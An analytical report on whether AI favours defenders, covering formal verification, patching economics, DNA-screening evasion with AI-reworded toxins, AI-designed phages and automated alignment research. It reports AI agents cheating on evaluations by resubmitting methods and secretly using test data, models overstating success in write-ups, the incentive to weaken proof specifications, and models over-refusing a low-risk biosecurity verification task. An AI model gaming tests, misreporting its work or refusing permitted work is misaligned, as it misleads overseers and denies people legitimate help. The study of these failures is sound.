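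Until recently, formal verification took too much work to be practical for most software. Experts spent years verifying seL4, an operating system core of only about 8,700 lines. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

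The project started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can't try every possible input, however long it runs. Claude instead proved that 239 test programs would finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes, which covers more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs. In the process, Claude found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years.

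These proofs favor defenders in a way that a list of flaws can't, because a correct proof gives an attacker almost nothing to exploit and also covers flaws that nobody has thought of. The work is still partly dual-use, since a failed proof attempt can reveal a bug. But once the maintainers have fixed the bug and completed the proof, an attacker would waste time searching that code for that kind of flaw.

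Anthropic's proofs have substantial limits. They apply to particular ways into each library, and to programs running on a simplified model of Linux and RISC-V, a chip design that few ordinary computers use. They also mostly concern memory errors, which by Mosk's count make up about 17% of all published flaws and 36% of those in the Glasswing firms' products. Eliminating memory errors would be a great achievement, but most flaws would remain.

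Many of the rest are *logic bugs*, where a program runs smoothly but breaks a rule it should follow, for example by showing a customer somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. To prove that a program has none, somebody first has to write the rules down.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the code library behind the Signal messaging service provides its main security guarantees, including that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The proof covers the unmodified compiled code that a phone's processor runs. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which describe what the library should do and how the processor behaves.

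Mistakes in those trusted lines can make a proof worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into a form a computer can check. The system had to translate a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). Its translation required *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement was true only because it never applied to anything. An AI that gets credit for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken a security rule in much the same way. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they seem right that deciding what to prove becomes the scarce skill as proofs get easier to produce.

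### Which conditions favour defence

The patch model explains why the same AI can make one product safer and another more dangerous. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of finding a flaw by themselves, so the expected harm without a patch is half of *H*. If the flaw is in a browser that updates itself, perhaps 95% of users will have the patch before attackers can exploit the flaw, and the expected harm falls to 5% of *H*. If the flaw is in a medical device that technicians update by hand, perhaps 30% of devices will have the patch by then, and the expected harm rises to 70% of *H*. The maker of the device would do better to warn hospitals privately and help them install the patch before announcing it.

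If attackers' AI improves until they have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, publishing the patch becomes the better choice for the device too, because 70% is less than 90%. But the hospitals are still worse off than when hardly anyone could have found the flaw, even though the manufacturer has the same AI and used it responsibly.

Defenders do best when they find a flaw before they release the software, because users don't have to install a patch and attackers can't learn about the flaw from one. A company that scans every code change before release gets this benefit permanently, as long as its AI finds most of what attackers' AI will find later. Proofs that the code is correct extend the benefit to flaws that neither side's AI has found. Old software benefits least, particularly if its maker has gone out of business or its users depend on it too much to turn it off.

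On present evidence, AI favours defenders who control their own code and can deliver updates quickly, such as Mozilla and the large Glasswing firms. It seems to favour attackers against everyone else, including hospitals and water utilities. The evidence for this is less direct, since it rests mainly on survey answers and the economics of crime, but the reasoning is strong. More capable models would help these organisations less than automatic updates, replacements for their oldest equipment, and someone to watch for intruders in the meantime.

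## Does AI help biodefence more than biological attack?

A browser's maker can fix a dangerous flaw in nearly every copy within days. Nobody can update people's bodies that quickly, so protection against disease usually arrives slowly and unevenly, as software fixes do on medical devices that technicians update by hand. But much of biodefence works without anyone knowing how a particular pathogen does harm. This gives defenders an advantage they lack in software, where fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it.

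### What biodefence consists of

*Biodefence* means preventing outbreaks and limiting their damage, whether they start naturally, by accident or through an attack. Its parts differ greatly in how much dangerous knowledge they need.

| Part | What it involves | Knowledge needed of how pathogens do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Watching hospital reports and sewage for signs of an outbreak | Little |
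| Checking DNA customers | Finding out who is ordering synthetic DNA, and why | Almost none |
| Checking DNA sequences | Comparing orders with sequences known to be dangerous | Some, and probably more in future |
| Vaccines and drugs | Designing, testing and making them | A lot, about the pathogen in question |
| Protective equipment and clean air | Masks, ventilation, filters and germicidal light | Almost none |

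A good respirator catches small particles because of the way they move through its fibres, so it works as well against a newly designed virus as against a long-known one. Detection can be almost as general. A laboratory that regularly sequences the genetic material in sewage can raise the alarm about any sequence that is quickly becoming more common, even if nobody yet knows what it does.

To design a vaccine, researchers usually need to know which part of the pathogen the immune system should attack and how the pathogen might change to escape. Someone who wanted to make the pathogen more dangerous would want to know the same things. The central argument therefore applies much better to vaccines than to masks.

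### A toxicity score in reverse

The best-known warning about AI design tools comes from chemistry. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who use AI to discover drugs, changed one of their molecule-generating models to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons and new structures that the model predicted would be more toxic.

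The team published the result as a warning, held back the operational details, and never made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods in cancer drug research, therefore concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model, but that nobody knows whether the new molecules are as toxic as the model predicted.

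This one skill has no level at which it is useful but not dangerous, because any improvement in the model's predictions helps both beneficial and harmful uses. But a list of candidate molecules is far from enough to cause a catastrophe. Someone would still have to choose one, work out how to make it, get the ingredients and avoid being killed in the process.

### Checking what people order

A biologist who needs a particular piece of DNA usually orders it from a company, which ships it within days. Before making the DNA, many of these companies run software that compares the order with the DNA of known toxins and pathogens. This step is a good place for a safeguard because a design on a computer is about to become a physical substance.

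Screening software detects known threats well. The US standards institute NIST sent the makers of several screening tools an unlabelled test set, and *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool flagged more than 95% of the sequences it should have. But the tools mostly detect sequences that resemble known threats, and two proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job.

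In late 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began testing whether AI could exploit this weakness. The team used freely available protein-design software to produce roughly 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. The team then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the screening tools. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

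*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening tools could not reliably detect the reworded versions. One tool flagged only about 23% of them, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025). Most of the toolmakers then patched their software, and the average detection rate rose to 72%. For the versions that computer measures rated most likely to work like the original protein, the final average was 97%, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues).

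The 23% is for one tool and the 72% is an average across several, so the two figures don't show that the patches tripled the detection rate. The 97% matters more than either, because a tool can safely miss a toxin that no longer works. That figure depends on the computer measures correctly predicting which versions would work.

The same researchers, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, set the patched tools harder tests in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). Two of the four tools did well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. The researchers conclude that patched tools are effective against current, widely used design software. Laboratory experiments with harmless proteins gave them some further reassurance, because the software struggled to produce proteins that both worked and were different enough to escape detection.

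They also expect this protection to weaken. If design software becomes able to make working proteins that hardly resemble natural ones, tools that look for resemblance will fail. Screening companies would then need software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does. People have begun to develop such software, but none is ready for use.

A screening company would use a model that predicts function to recognise a disguised toxin, and an attacker could use the same model to check whether a disguised toxin still works. According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, an April 2026 article, repairing DNA screening will probably require the same AI technology that threatens it. Differential access suits this case unusually well, though, because there are few screening companies and their customers never need to use the model themselves.

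Some specialists think the danger from reworded proteins is easy to exaggerate. Natalio Krasnogor, a professor of computing science and synthetic biology at Newcastle University, takes the risk seriously, but he told the Science Media Centre that turning an AI-designed sequence into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Ticong reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University worries that too much attention to software flaws could distract people from secret state weapons programmes. States with their own laboratories may never need to order DNA from a supplier.

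### Checking who is ordering

A company that receives a DNA order can check the customer as well as the sequence before it ships. For this reason, IFP, an American think tank, calls DNA orders the most promising place to intervene.

When software flags an order, someone has to find out whether the customer really works at the institute they name and has a good reason to want the sequence. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that these checks cost £73 per flagged order, compared with 53p for checking the sequence. It adds that no country explicitly requires DNA companies to screen their customers.

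The team gave AI models and two human experts the same 41 customer profiles, based on real researchers. The screeners looked up employers, email addresses, sanctions lists and past publications. The best AI system made the right judgement 90.2% of the time and the experts 89.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Checking a customer cost $1.18 with AI, including a person's time for the final decision, and $14.04 without it. Both experts were co-authors of the study, and the researcher who marked the answers could often tell which screener had written them. But the cost difference is so large that modest marking errors would hardly matter.

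A model can do this work by searching publications and reading staff pages, without knowing how a pathogen does harm. The task carried almost no risk, but several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, refused it so often on biosecurity grounds that the team had to leave them out. Defenders therefore couldn't rely on those models for this work.

Cheaper checks help only if companies carry them out, and Ticong notes that some still don't screen orders at all. An attacker will prefer one of those companies. A law requiring every company to screen orders might therefore protect people more than a better model would, and AI has made such a law cheaper to obey.

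### AI-written viruses that kill bacteria

A *bacteriophage*, or phage, is a virus that infects only bacteria. Doctors can use phages to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute published the first working phage genomes that an AI had written from beginning to end.

The researchers started from a well-studied phage with fewer than 6,000 DNA letters, compared with about three billion in the human genome. The AI generated thousands of candidate genomes, and the team used its own software to choose the most promising. According to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), the researchers made and tested nearly 300, and 16 were effective. A mixture of the 16 quickly killed *E. coli* bacteria that had become immune to the natural phage. An AI that can write many different phages is useful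 because bacteria find it harder to resist many at once.

In April 2025 the US National Academies judged that AI tools could not design a virus. *ADAPT*, a 2026 proposal for a programme to detect pathogens made with the help of AI, points out that the phage genomes made this judgement out of date within five months. It adds that the new genomes still closely resemble natural ones, so existing DNA screening would recognise them. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* cautions that the phage study does not show AI can design a pandemic virus.

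The AI was Evo 2, whose training data left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Smithsonian Magazine reports that, as a further precaution, the team worked under stricter laboratory conditions than phage research normally requires. Thomas Inglesby and the biosecurity researcher Moritz Hanke, both of Johns Hopkins University, praised the exclusion of those viruses but warned that further training could partly undo it, as the earlier tests of Evo 2 had suggested. Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* quotes them as saying that how easily and how far it could be undone are open questions.

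Inglesby and Hanke oppose using such data to generate genomes for viruses that infect people, animals or plants. They write that the ability to compose viral genomes now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not", as CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports.

Brian Hie, who led the development of Evo 2, defends its free release by arguing that natural pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to get and produce, and that tools like his strengthen defences against both. He is probably right about the present, but the comparison is less reassuring about the future, because people have some immunity to many natural pathogens and drugs for some of them, and a new virus might escape both. Nobody knows how soon that could happen. An expert interviewed by Scientific American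 in August could not say whether early signs of an ability to design viruses would become a full ability within six months, a year or longer.

### How much AI helps a beginner

A drug company's model is of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. The worry about chatbots is that they could teach such a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this so far.

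Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks used safe materials but required many of the same skills as making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the participants could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which supplies to use, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

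Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant on any single task either. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also generally got further through the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

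The trial had nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of people to succeed with AI and 12% without, far more than actually succeeded.

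The trial also ended in August 2025. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so participants did most of the work with older models. As of December 2026, the results describe models that are at least fifteen months out of date. Those models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies, and beginners couldn't tell. A newer model that made fewer of these mistakes might help beginners a good deal more, though they would still have to do the physical lab work themselves.

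Anthropic sets a lower risk threshold for AI help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the tests behind such judgements would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

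These judgements don't contradict the trial. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved in hands-on work, whereas a company deciding on safeguards has good reason to be cautious before anyone has run such an experiment. The judgements and the trial also concern different people. An expert can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so AI might help a trained biologist with bad intentions much more than it helped the participants in Boston. There are far fewer such biologists, but the trial didn't measure how much more dangerous AI would make them.

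### Hours to design, months to protect

AI has made designing things in biology very fast, but it has not done the same for protecting people.

| Work | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Generating the candidate toxic molecules | Under six hours |
| Repeating the Microsoft team's experiment, for someone with the tools and expertise | A few hours |
| Developing tests and patches for the screening tools | Ten months |
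| Choosing the design of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine | About two days |
| Testing that vaccine, preparing to make it and getting American approval for emergency use | About eleven months |

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team treated the weakness like a newly discovered software flaw, so it kept the work confidential for the ten months and told the public only after the toolmakers had adopted the patches. This went well by the standards of software security. But if an attacker had found the weakness first, the defenders would have needed most of a year to respond.

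The vaccine figures give less reason to hope that AI design will protect people. Moderna and its government partners chose their design about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. An AI that did the same work instantly would have shortened the wait for approval by less than 1%. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all the time, and people in many countries waited much longer for a dose.

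A delay of that length is very harmful while an outbreak is growing. If cases double every ten days, they multiply about a thousandfold in 100 days, unless people change their behaviour or the virus runs out of people to infect first. IFP expects the response to a biological attack in the near future to look much like the response to Covid-19, with people in lockdown until vaccines or drugs become widely available.

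The table makes attack look easier than it is, though, because it compares a finished defence with an unfinished attack. An attacker also has to make the biological agent, find out whether it works, and spread it. Even a skilled team got working phages from only about one in eighteen of the genomes it tested, and most of the beginners in Boston failed at much simpler work. But defenders, unlike attackers, have to show that a vaccine is safe before giving it to millions of healthy people, and that will remain true however good AI becomes.

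The balance therefore depends heavily on which physical steps AI speeds up. Robotic laboratories where an AI can run its own experiments would help drug companies, but they would also remove the obstacle that now stops most would-be attackers. Faster trials and factories would help defenders almost exclusively, because attackers have little use for either. Early detection also helps defenders a lot. If cases double every ten days, noticing the outbreak twenty days sooner means a quarter as many cases when the response begins.

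### Defences that need no dangerous capability

Masks and clean air don't have to wait for anyone to identify the pathogen. Let *R* be the average number of people each infected person infects, and let *c* be the share of those infections that a set of measures prevents. The outbreak shrinks if

*R*(1 − *c*) < 1, or equivalently *c* > 1 − 1/*R*.

If *R* is 3, the measures together have to prevent just over two thirds of infections, but no single measure has to prevent that many. If masks prevent 40% of infections and cleaner air prevents half of the rest, 30% remain and *R* falls to 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, and the measures help much less against a disease that doesn't spread through the air. But the calculation doesn't depend on how the virus makes people ill or who designed it.

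A model that knew very little about pathogens could support customer checks, the general kind of detection, and much of the work that follows an approval, such as scheduling factories and getting doses to clinics. The case for giving a model dangerous knowledge is therefore limited to vaccines, drugs and the checking of unfamiliar DNA, where a fairly small number of vetted specialists could use it. Withholding such knowledge from the public hinders defenders much less in biology than withholding hacking skill does in software, where anyone who maintains a program may need it.

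The central argument's second premise, that the job requires the dangerous capability, is false for these safer defences. For some of them, the first premise, that the plan needs early AI to do the job, is also doubtful. Engineers already know how to filter the air in a school and how to make a respirator that lasts for years, but most schools have no one to pay for the filters.

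## Can AI speed up alignment research more than capabilities research?

Alignment research is a kind of AI research, unlike pandemic defenses such as cleaning a school's air, which can be done without knowing anything about viruses. An AI that did alignment research well could probably also help build more capable AI. The hope that early AI will make later AI safer therefore depends on whether it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research.

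### The skills the two kinds of research use

Suppose an alignment researcher is testing whether a new training method makes a model more honest. She writes the code, trains the model, runs tests and studies the results. A colleague who wants the model to be better at mathematics follows the same steps. Their jobs differ most in how they judge success.

| Skill | Use in capabilities research | Use in alignment research |
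|---|---|---|
| Coding | Making training faster and cheaper | Building tests, monitors and training methods |
| Running experiments | Finding out whether a change raises scores | Finding out whether a change reduces a bad behaviour |
| Judging ideas without a clear test | Choosing which expensive idea to try | Deciding what good behaviour in tests implies about a stronger model |

AI has mastered these skills roughly in the order that researchers expected. The people interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that by May 2026, AI systems were writing much of the code and, increasingly, writing the tests and checking the results. It cites measurements showing that in 2022, the longest tasks AI could complete about half the time were ones that take a skilled person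 30 seconds. By early 2026, they were ones that take about 12 hours.

Better coding helps both kinds of research. Poor judgement probably holds back alignment more, because a capabilities researcher can often settle an argument by training the model and looking at its score.

One advantage of alignment research is that many of its experiments use small models and are limited mainly by people's time. Cheap AI labour could speed these up more than tests of new designs for the largest models, which need an enormous amount of computing power no matter how many researchers are available.

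### Why learning to aim an AI may show how to improve it

Nate Soares argued in 2023 that alignment and capabilities research share results as well as skills. Developers train large models without knowing in detail how they work. Soares expects the details to be a mess of hacks and coincidences that happen to produce good answers. People would have to untangle this mess to aim such a system reliably at a goal. But the mess also makes the system wasteful and error-prone, so the people untangling it would find ways to make it faster and more accurate.

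He expects them to find those improvements first, because it is easier to notice that a system is working inefficiently than to work out what goal it is pursuing. Someone nearby could then use the improvements to build a stronger AI before anyone had learned to control the old one's goals. On this view, alignment research always lags behind capabilities research, and using AI to do it doesn't help, because the AI would be able to advance capabilities long before it could solve alignment.

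Reinforcement learning from human feedback, Pachocki's example of the overlap, fits this argument well. The argument is most persuasive for research into how models work in general, and less so for work such as a test that detects when a model is flattering its user, which gives a developer little help in making the model more capable. Soares also assumes that companies wouldn't soon find the same improvements anyway, which is doubtful given how much they spend looking for them.

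A related problem affects how people measure progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety tests with a single score for their general capability. More capable models did better on many of the safety tests. For example, a model can pass a test of truthfulness about common misconceptions by knowing more facts. Scores on such a test will rise as companies build stronger models, even if nobody works on safety.

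Researchers have since designed tests that separate the two better. One of them, MASK (Ren et al., 2025), checks whether a model under pressure will state something it believes to be false. Knowing more doesn't help a model pass if it lies. The correlations in the 2024 study are a good reason to check whether a supposed improvement in safety is only an improvement in knowledge, but they don't show that alignment *research* advances capabilities.

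### What people can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge *number-go-up* research by whether a measure such as a score or the cost of training improved. They judge *normal science* by whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts, and whether the mathematics is right. For *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they can't rely on experiments or proofs and mostly have to think about whether an argument is good.

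A lot of capabilities research consists of improving a measurable score. Much alignment research is ordinary empirical work, but some of its most important questions are conceptual. For instance, nobody can safely test whether a model that is honest in the laboratory would stay honest if it had a real chance to seize power.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part of alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He would then use a huge amount of that AI labour to improve how people check everything else. AIs could run thousands of experiments on how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, which might help with the research that is harder to automate.

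He also takes some comfort in other fields having trouble evaluating AI's work, because this gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem. But they might solve it for capabilities research first, and too late for alignment. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work for an AI to learn from and few experts to grade its attempts.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less hopeful about separating the checkable work from the rest. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they call a task *crisp* if success is verifiable and *fuzzy* if reasonable experts may disagree about whether it succeeded. They argue that many tasks that look crisp contain fuzzy decisions. For example, an AI that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make the test, and how to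 interpret an ambiguous result.

They argue that this could end in disaster even if the AI researchers aren't scheming. People would combine many studies into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be dangerous. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If all three depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as one in ten. AI researchers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share such an assumption.

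AIs' mistakes may also be harder to spot than people's. An AI setting up a test for scheming might name a file in a way that lets the tested model recognize the test, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. And because developers train AIs partly on human approval, the remaining errors tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous model before anyone runs those experiments.

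A tenfold increase in finished experiments is worth much less than a tenfold increase in reliable conclusions, because people still have to check the work, and each mistake they miss can mislead researchers who build on it.

### AI agents that repaired known failures

By early 2026, researchers were using AI agents to build tests of models' behaviour and to watch for misaligned actions. The most informative public experiment so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which went further and had agents invent remedies for ten failures, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests hidden in a role-play.

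For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored that model on three to five tests. The copies could see one another's scores and build on one another's code, but they couldn't see the test questions or imitate a stronger model's good behaviour.

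On each test, researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the method closed. The score was the geometric mean of these results. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent had to improve the behaviour on every test to score above zero. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general capability.

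For each of the ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's scores on these ten failures. Anthropic didn't measure other failures in that trial.

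Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the people had up to eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

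Monitoring detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others secretly used test data. When agents tried to improve only one test score, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

This is good evidence that AI can greatly speed up alignment research when people already know what the failure looks like and have several reliable tests for it. People chose and validated those tests, which turned an alignment problem into what Carlsmith calls number-go-up research. Capabilities researchers seldom have to take that step because they already have plenty of scores to improve, and much the same set of agents could work on raising a mathematics score.

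### Where AI research agents still fail

Agents do much worse on problems that nobody has turned into a score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that many earlier evaluations tested only narrow tasks with easily verified answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

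Capabilities research also has problems that agents can't yet solve. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even with prior knowledge of the human method.

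That test had a clear score, so a lack of feedback wasn't the only difficulty. Coming up with a really new idea is hard in either field, and an AI that became good at it would speed up both.

### How much faster AI progress has become

The best evidence of an overall speed-up comes from Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, used the company's internal data to estimate how quickly its models were improving. It estimated that they were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

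By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusual strength to more computing power and investment. FutureSearch notes that the model's documentation lists both of the company's thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. In late November, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains, The News International reported.

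Both accounts could be right, since the two companies may use AI differently and measured different things. Asking staff how much faster they work is an unreliable way to decide between them. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its size and how it framed its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

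None of these estimates gives a separate figure for the speed of alignment research. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current models automate each one. Repeating these ratings over time could show whether alignment's slowest tasks are speeding up too.

METR's figure is for well-specified tasks, and an AI that improves faster at those than at other tasks will help most with research whose results can be clearly scored. For now, AI is therefore probably speeding up capabilities research more than alignment research as a whole, even though some alignment work now takes very little effort with AI.

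### If one goes five times faster and the other three

Suppose that, without AI's help, capabilities researchers would take ten years to build an AI able to take over. Alignment researchers would do ten years of work in the meantime. If AI makes capabilities research five times faster and alignment research three times faster, the dangerous AI arrives in two years, and alignment researchers will have done only six years' worth of work.

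If the original wait is *T* years, and AI speeds up capabilities research by a factor of *c* and alignment research by a factor of *a*, the time available is *T*/*c* and the alignment work done is *aT*/*c*. AI increases the total amount of alignment work only if *a* is greater than *c*.

| Case | Time until the dangerous AI | Alignment work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 10 years | 10 years' worth |
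| Capabilities 5 times faster, alignment 3 times | 2 years | 6 years' worth |
| Both 5 times faster | 2 years | 10 years' worth |
| Capabilities 5 times faster, alignment 3 times, with a 16-month pause in capabilities research | 3 years 4 months | 10 years' worth |

If solving alignment takes eight years' worth of work, researchers would finish with two years to spare without AI, but would run out of time with it. The pause in the last row makes up for four years of work in much less time, because AI keeps helping with alignment while capabilities research stops. Faster alignment research therefore makes a short pause more valuable.

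The calculation treats a year's worth of work as the same however quickly people do it, but some work needs calendar time. If researchers do ten years of work in two, a campaign for a new law has two years instead of ten. Soares has made a similar point about theory. In his example, alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years, of which 900 can be shared among many people. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help, because someone has to rethink the basic ideas before others can build on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves too little time for those pieces, even if the shared work gets finished as a result.

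Adding AI labour differs from adding people because AIs can be faster as well as more numerous. An AI that thought thirty times faster than a person could do 25 years of thinking in ten months. But it would have to be good at rethinking basic ideas, which is close to the conceptual work that current models do worst.

### Training AI for the conceptual work

A threefold speed-up can hide a large imbalance. Suppose a quarter of the time people spend on alignment goes on conceptual work, which AI doesn't speed up at all, while AI makes everything else nine times faster. The overall speed-up is

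1 / (0.25 + 0.75/9) = 3.

Even if the other work took no time, the overall speed-up could not exceed 4. But doubling the speed of the conceptual work raises the overall speed-up from 3 to 4.8.

For this reason, some researchers want to improve the skills that alignment most needs without improving everything else. Greenblatt's proposal to defer to the weakest adequate AI also depends on such skills arriving early enough. A project on the funding site Manifund aims to get existing models to reason better about questions with no accessible right answer.

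*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this ability. Most of the index depends on how closely a model's ratings of philosophical and strategic arguments match those of human experts. The rest tests whether the model can reason about decision theory, the study of rational choice, and whether its opinions are consistent. For example, it shouldn't give a higher probability to two events both happening than to one of them happening. In August, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of an estimated practical maximum of about 91. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with her, though other experts who rated some of the same arguments mostly agreed with her.

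In a 2026 debate about the "differential acceleration" of skills useful for alignment, LessWrong users discussed whether anyone should try to raise such scores. The post that started the debate argued that this was a bad bet. Poor judgement and unreliability on questions without clear answers hold back both alignment and capabilities research, so fixing them would probably speed up both. Training in one subject might also improve performance in others. Practice on logic puzzles has improved models' mathematics, and asking a model to think step by step, which seemed harmless, helped lead to today's reasoning models. Even a technique that improved only philosophy could show companies how to improve other skills.

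The author also worried about lost time. People campaigning for a pause or building ways to verify other countries' use of AI chips need years, and better AI might not help them much. The author expected trust to be a bigger obstacle than skill when handing alignment research to AI.

The main critic in the comments, who had helped build a set of decision-theory questions for testing models, accepted that some spillover was likely but expected it to be small. The critic argued that AI companies already work extremely hard on their models' research skills, so an outsider with a philosophy dataset is unlikely to add much. Staff at the companies often told the critic that such a dataset was too far from their models' everyday tasks to help with them.

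The author had objected that it is hard to believe three things at once: that these skills are easy to improve, that they overlap with capabilities research, and that capabilities research has no easy gains left. The critic offered a counterexample using Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. Someone could probably make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu while hardly improving its ability to debate ethics in English, even though the two skills overlap heavily.

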